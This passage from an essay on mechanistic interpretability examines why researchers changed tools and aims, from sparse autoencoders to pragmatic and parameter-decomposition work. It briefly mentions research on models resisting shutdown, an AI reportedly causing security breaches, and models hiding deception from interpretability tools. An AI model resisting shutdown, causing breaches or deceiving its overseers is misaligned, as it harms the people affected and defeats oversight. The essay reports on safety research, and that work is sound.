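Short timelines make pragmatic work more attractive, but they don't determine what a researcher will choose. Someone who expects very powerful AI within a few years has less reason to start a 20-year project. Nanda's doubts were partly about time, because he didn't see how researchers could reach a deep and reliable understanding before competition pushed companies to deploy AI at or above human level. But Nanda and colleagues say they would keep roughly the same approach even if AGI were 20 years away. Dario Amodei, who also thought powerful AI might be close, responded by calling for more investment in interpretability.

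Access to leading models is probably a smaller influence. It helped Lindsey's group find problems in new Claude models that outsiders couldn't study. But Gao, who works at OpenAI, chose to train his own small models. To investigate shutdown resistance, the DeepMind team mostly needed to read what a model wrote and change its instructions. Nanda told Wiblin that people outside the big companies could do the same kind of research with good public models. Access affects which projects are easy, but researchers with similar access have used it for different purposes.

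Employers' needs better explain what happened at Anthropic. Lindsey writes that the team has put a lot of effort into investigating incidents of misbehaviour and explaining their causes to the public. A company has obvious reasons to want this work. OpenAI had a similar need. The Information reports that Sam Altman and other leaders spoke to Goodfire several times during the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company.

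Even so, an urgent practical problem doesn't always lead a company to pragmatic research. The Information also reports that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata, whose work aims at a much fuller understanding of networks. Chris Olah kept his programme's ambitious aim as he moved from Google to OpenAI and then to Anthropic. Employers can decide what to fund, but one employer can want both kinds of work.

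Some of the apparent conflict may also be a sensible division of labour. Nanda and colleagues advise researchers to choose problems where they have an advantage, and call reverse-engineering "one bet among several". If everyone agreed, the two camps would disagree only about how many people each should have. But *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the score, because in practice the second goal crowds out the first.

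### A field in crisis?

Sharkey explains the changes using a model from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science. In Kuhn's model, researchers in an established field share a paradigm, a set of concepts, methods and standards for what counts as a contribution. They use it to solve puzzles, but they can't explain some results with it, and these are called anomalies. When enough anomalies accumulate, the field enters a crisis and researchers question its assumptions, until they generally accept a new paradigm that handles the anomalies better.

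Sharkey argues that mechanistic interpretability took over its paradigm from neuroscience and connectionism, and has since gone through smaller changes that he calls waves:

- **The first wave, from about 2012 to 2021.** Researchers set out to show that networks contained structure that people could understand. Neurons with several unrelated meanings caused a crisis.
- **The second wave, from about 2022.** Researchers explained these neurons by superposition and used SAEs to look for features spread across many neurons.
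- **The second crisis, from 2025.** SAEs had produced anomalies of their own, and researchers began to question the approach more openly.

Some of these anomalies go beyond poor task scores. A network may represent something in several dimensions, such as the days of the week arranged in a circle, and researchers have no general way to decide where such a feature begins and ends. Larger dictionaries break features into smaller ones without reaching a clear set of basic units. Features can also be arranged in geometric patterns that the theory doesn't explain.

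Sharkey thinks parameter decomposition could lead to a third wave. The method treats mechanisms as the basic units of a network and defines a feature as whatever property of the input activates a mechanism. Because the pieces must add up to the original weights, the method can't leave a mechanism out altogether, and there is a limit to how finely it can split them. In 2025, Sharkey said that the method solved the anomalies only in theory. The later decomposition of a 67-million-parameter language model was an important step, but the model was still tiny.

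This account explains the rise and decline of SAEs better than Abbott's. It doesn't depend on a shortage of jobs or a change of generation, and it allows founders to change their minds when their methods stop solving problems. But it covers only the bottom-up side. It also doesn't explain the pragmatic turn well, because the DeepMind team offered no better theory of features and decided that many useful projects didn't need one.

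Kuhn's terms are also nearly as flexible as Abbott's. Sharkey admits that his argument is vague and partly subjective, and he works on the method he suggests might come next. A year earlier, in *mech interp lacks good paradigms*, Daniel Tan had used Kuhn to reach a different diagnosis, that the field had no satisfactory paradigm in the first place. He mentioned a thought experiment about applying neuroscience methods to a microprocessor, which engineers already understand completely. Removing its parts one at a time would not reveal how it works. Tan worried that interpretability researchers might similarly be collecting facts without good enough concepts to make sense of them.

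A fairer test of Kuhn's model would be whether researchers now converge on a successor that handles the anomalies better, as the model predicts. So far they have not chosen between at least three candidates: parameter decomposition, training sparse models, and Cammarata's return to neurons, which is based on the view that superposition itself is the mistake.

### Settled tools, contested aims

The best explanation probably combines parts of these accounts. Evidence can settle which tool suits a task even while researchers disagree about which tasks matter and how much understanding is enough. Nanda, Gao and Sharkey had all worked on SAEs and had reasons to want them to succeed, but all three later put their main effort elsewhere. Only Nanda gave up on full understanding. Anthropic's continued use of SAEs also fits this explanation, because it uses them to find unexpected things in a model,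 the task they suit best.

The disagreement about aims is partly about how much assurance to demand. Wiblin suggested to Nanda that even if researchers understood 90 percent of a model, it could hide deception in the rest. Nanda accepted that interpretability could not rule this out, but thought a moderately reliable way to catch a deceptive model would be very valuable alongside other safeguards. Gao wants explanations that will still hold for future models. An experiment can measure how many lies a detector catches, but people have to decide whether that is enough, and their answer depends on what other safeguards they expect to have.

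Aims can change too, as they did in Lindsey's team, mostly because of new circumstances. This suggests that researchers change tools when a method fails, and change aims when their situation or their judgement of what is feasible changes. This is an inference from public statements by a few prominent people, who may have had other reasons they didn't give.

Like Abbott's theory, this explanation holds that people can accumulate facts and methods without agreeing on where to start. But unlike his, it doesn't depend on people forgetting the old ideas, competing for scarce posts or belonging to a new generation. It also doesn't predict whether the disagreement will continue, whereas Abbott expects the same opposition to return.

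### How to tell the explanations apart

Suppose someone develops a method that traces a model's mechanisms cheaply and predicts dangerous behaviour in new models better than probes, prompts or reading their reasoning. Suppose too that researchers everywhere can use it. The explanations lead to different expectations about what would happen next:

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Evidence decides everything | Both camps adopt the method, and the argument about aims soon fades |
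| Evidence settles tools but not aims | Both camps adopt the method, but the same people still disagree about how much to explain |
| Abbott's fractal cycle | The method wins, then a new generation of its users divides over understanding and use, often under new names |
| Kuhn's model | Researchers agree on the basic units of a network and return to solving smaller puzzles |
| Employers' needs | Researchers adopt the method when it suits their company, and change aims when they change jobs |
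| Expected arrival of AGI | Researchers who expect it soon use the method for urgent problems, while the others look for a fuller explanation |

An observer could begin testing some of these without such a method by following the 29 researchers who wrote the January 2025 review and recording when each one changes tools, aims, employer or expectations about AGI. If changes of tool usually follow negative results, while changes of aim follow new jobs or new expectations, the combined explanation gains support. Chughtai's case can't separate the causes, because he changed both his employer and his approach in 2025. Lindsey's case is more informative because he stayed at Anthropic, although the company's needs changed. The most useful cases would be researchers who move to a company with different priorities and keep their aims, or who stay where they are and change their aims after a particular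 experiment.
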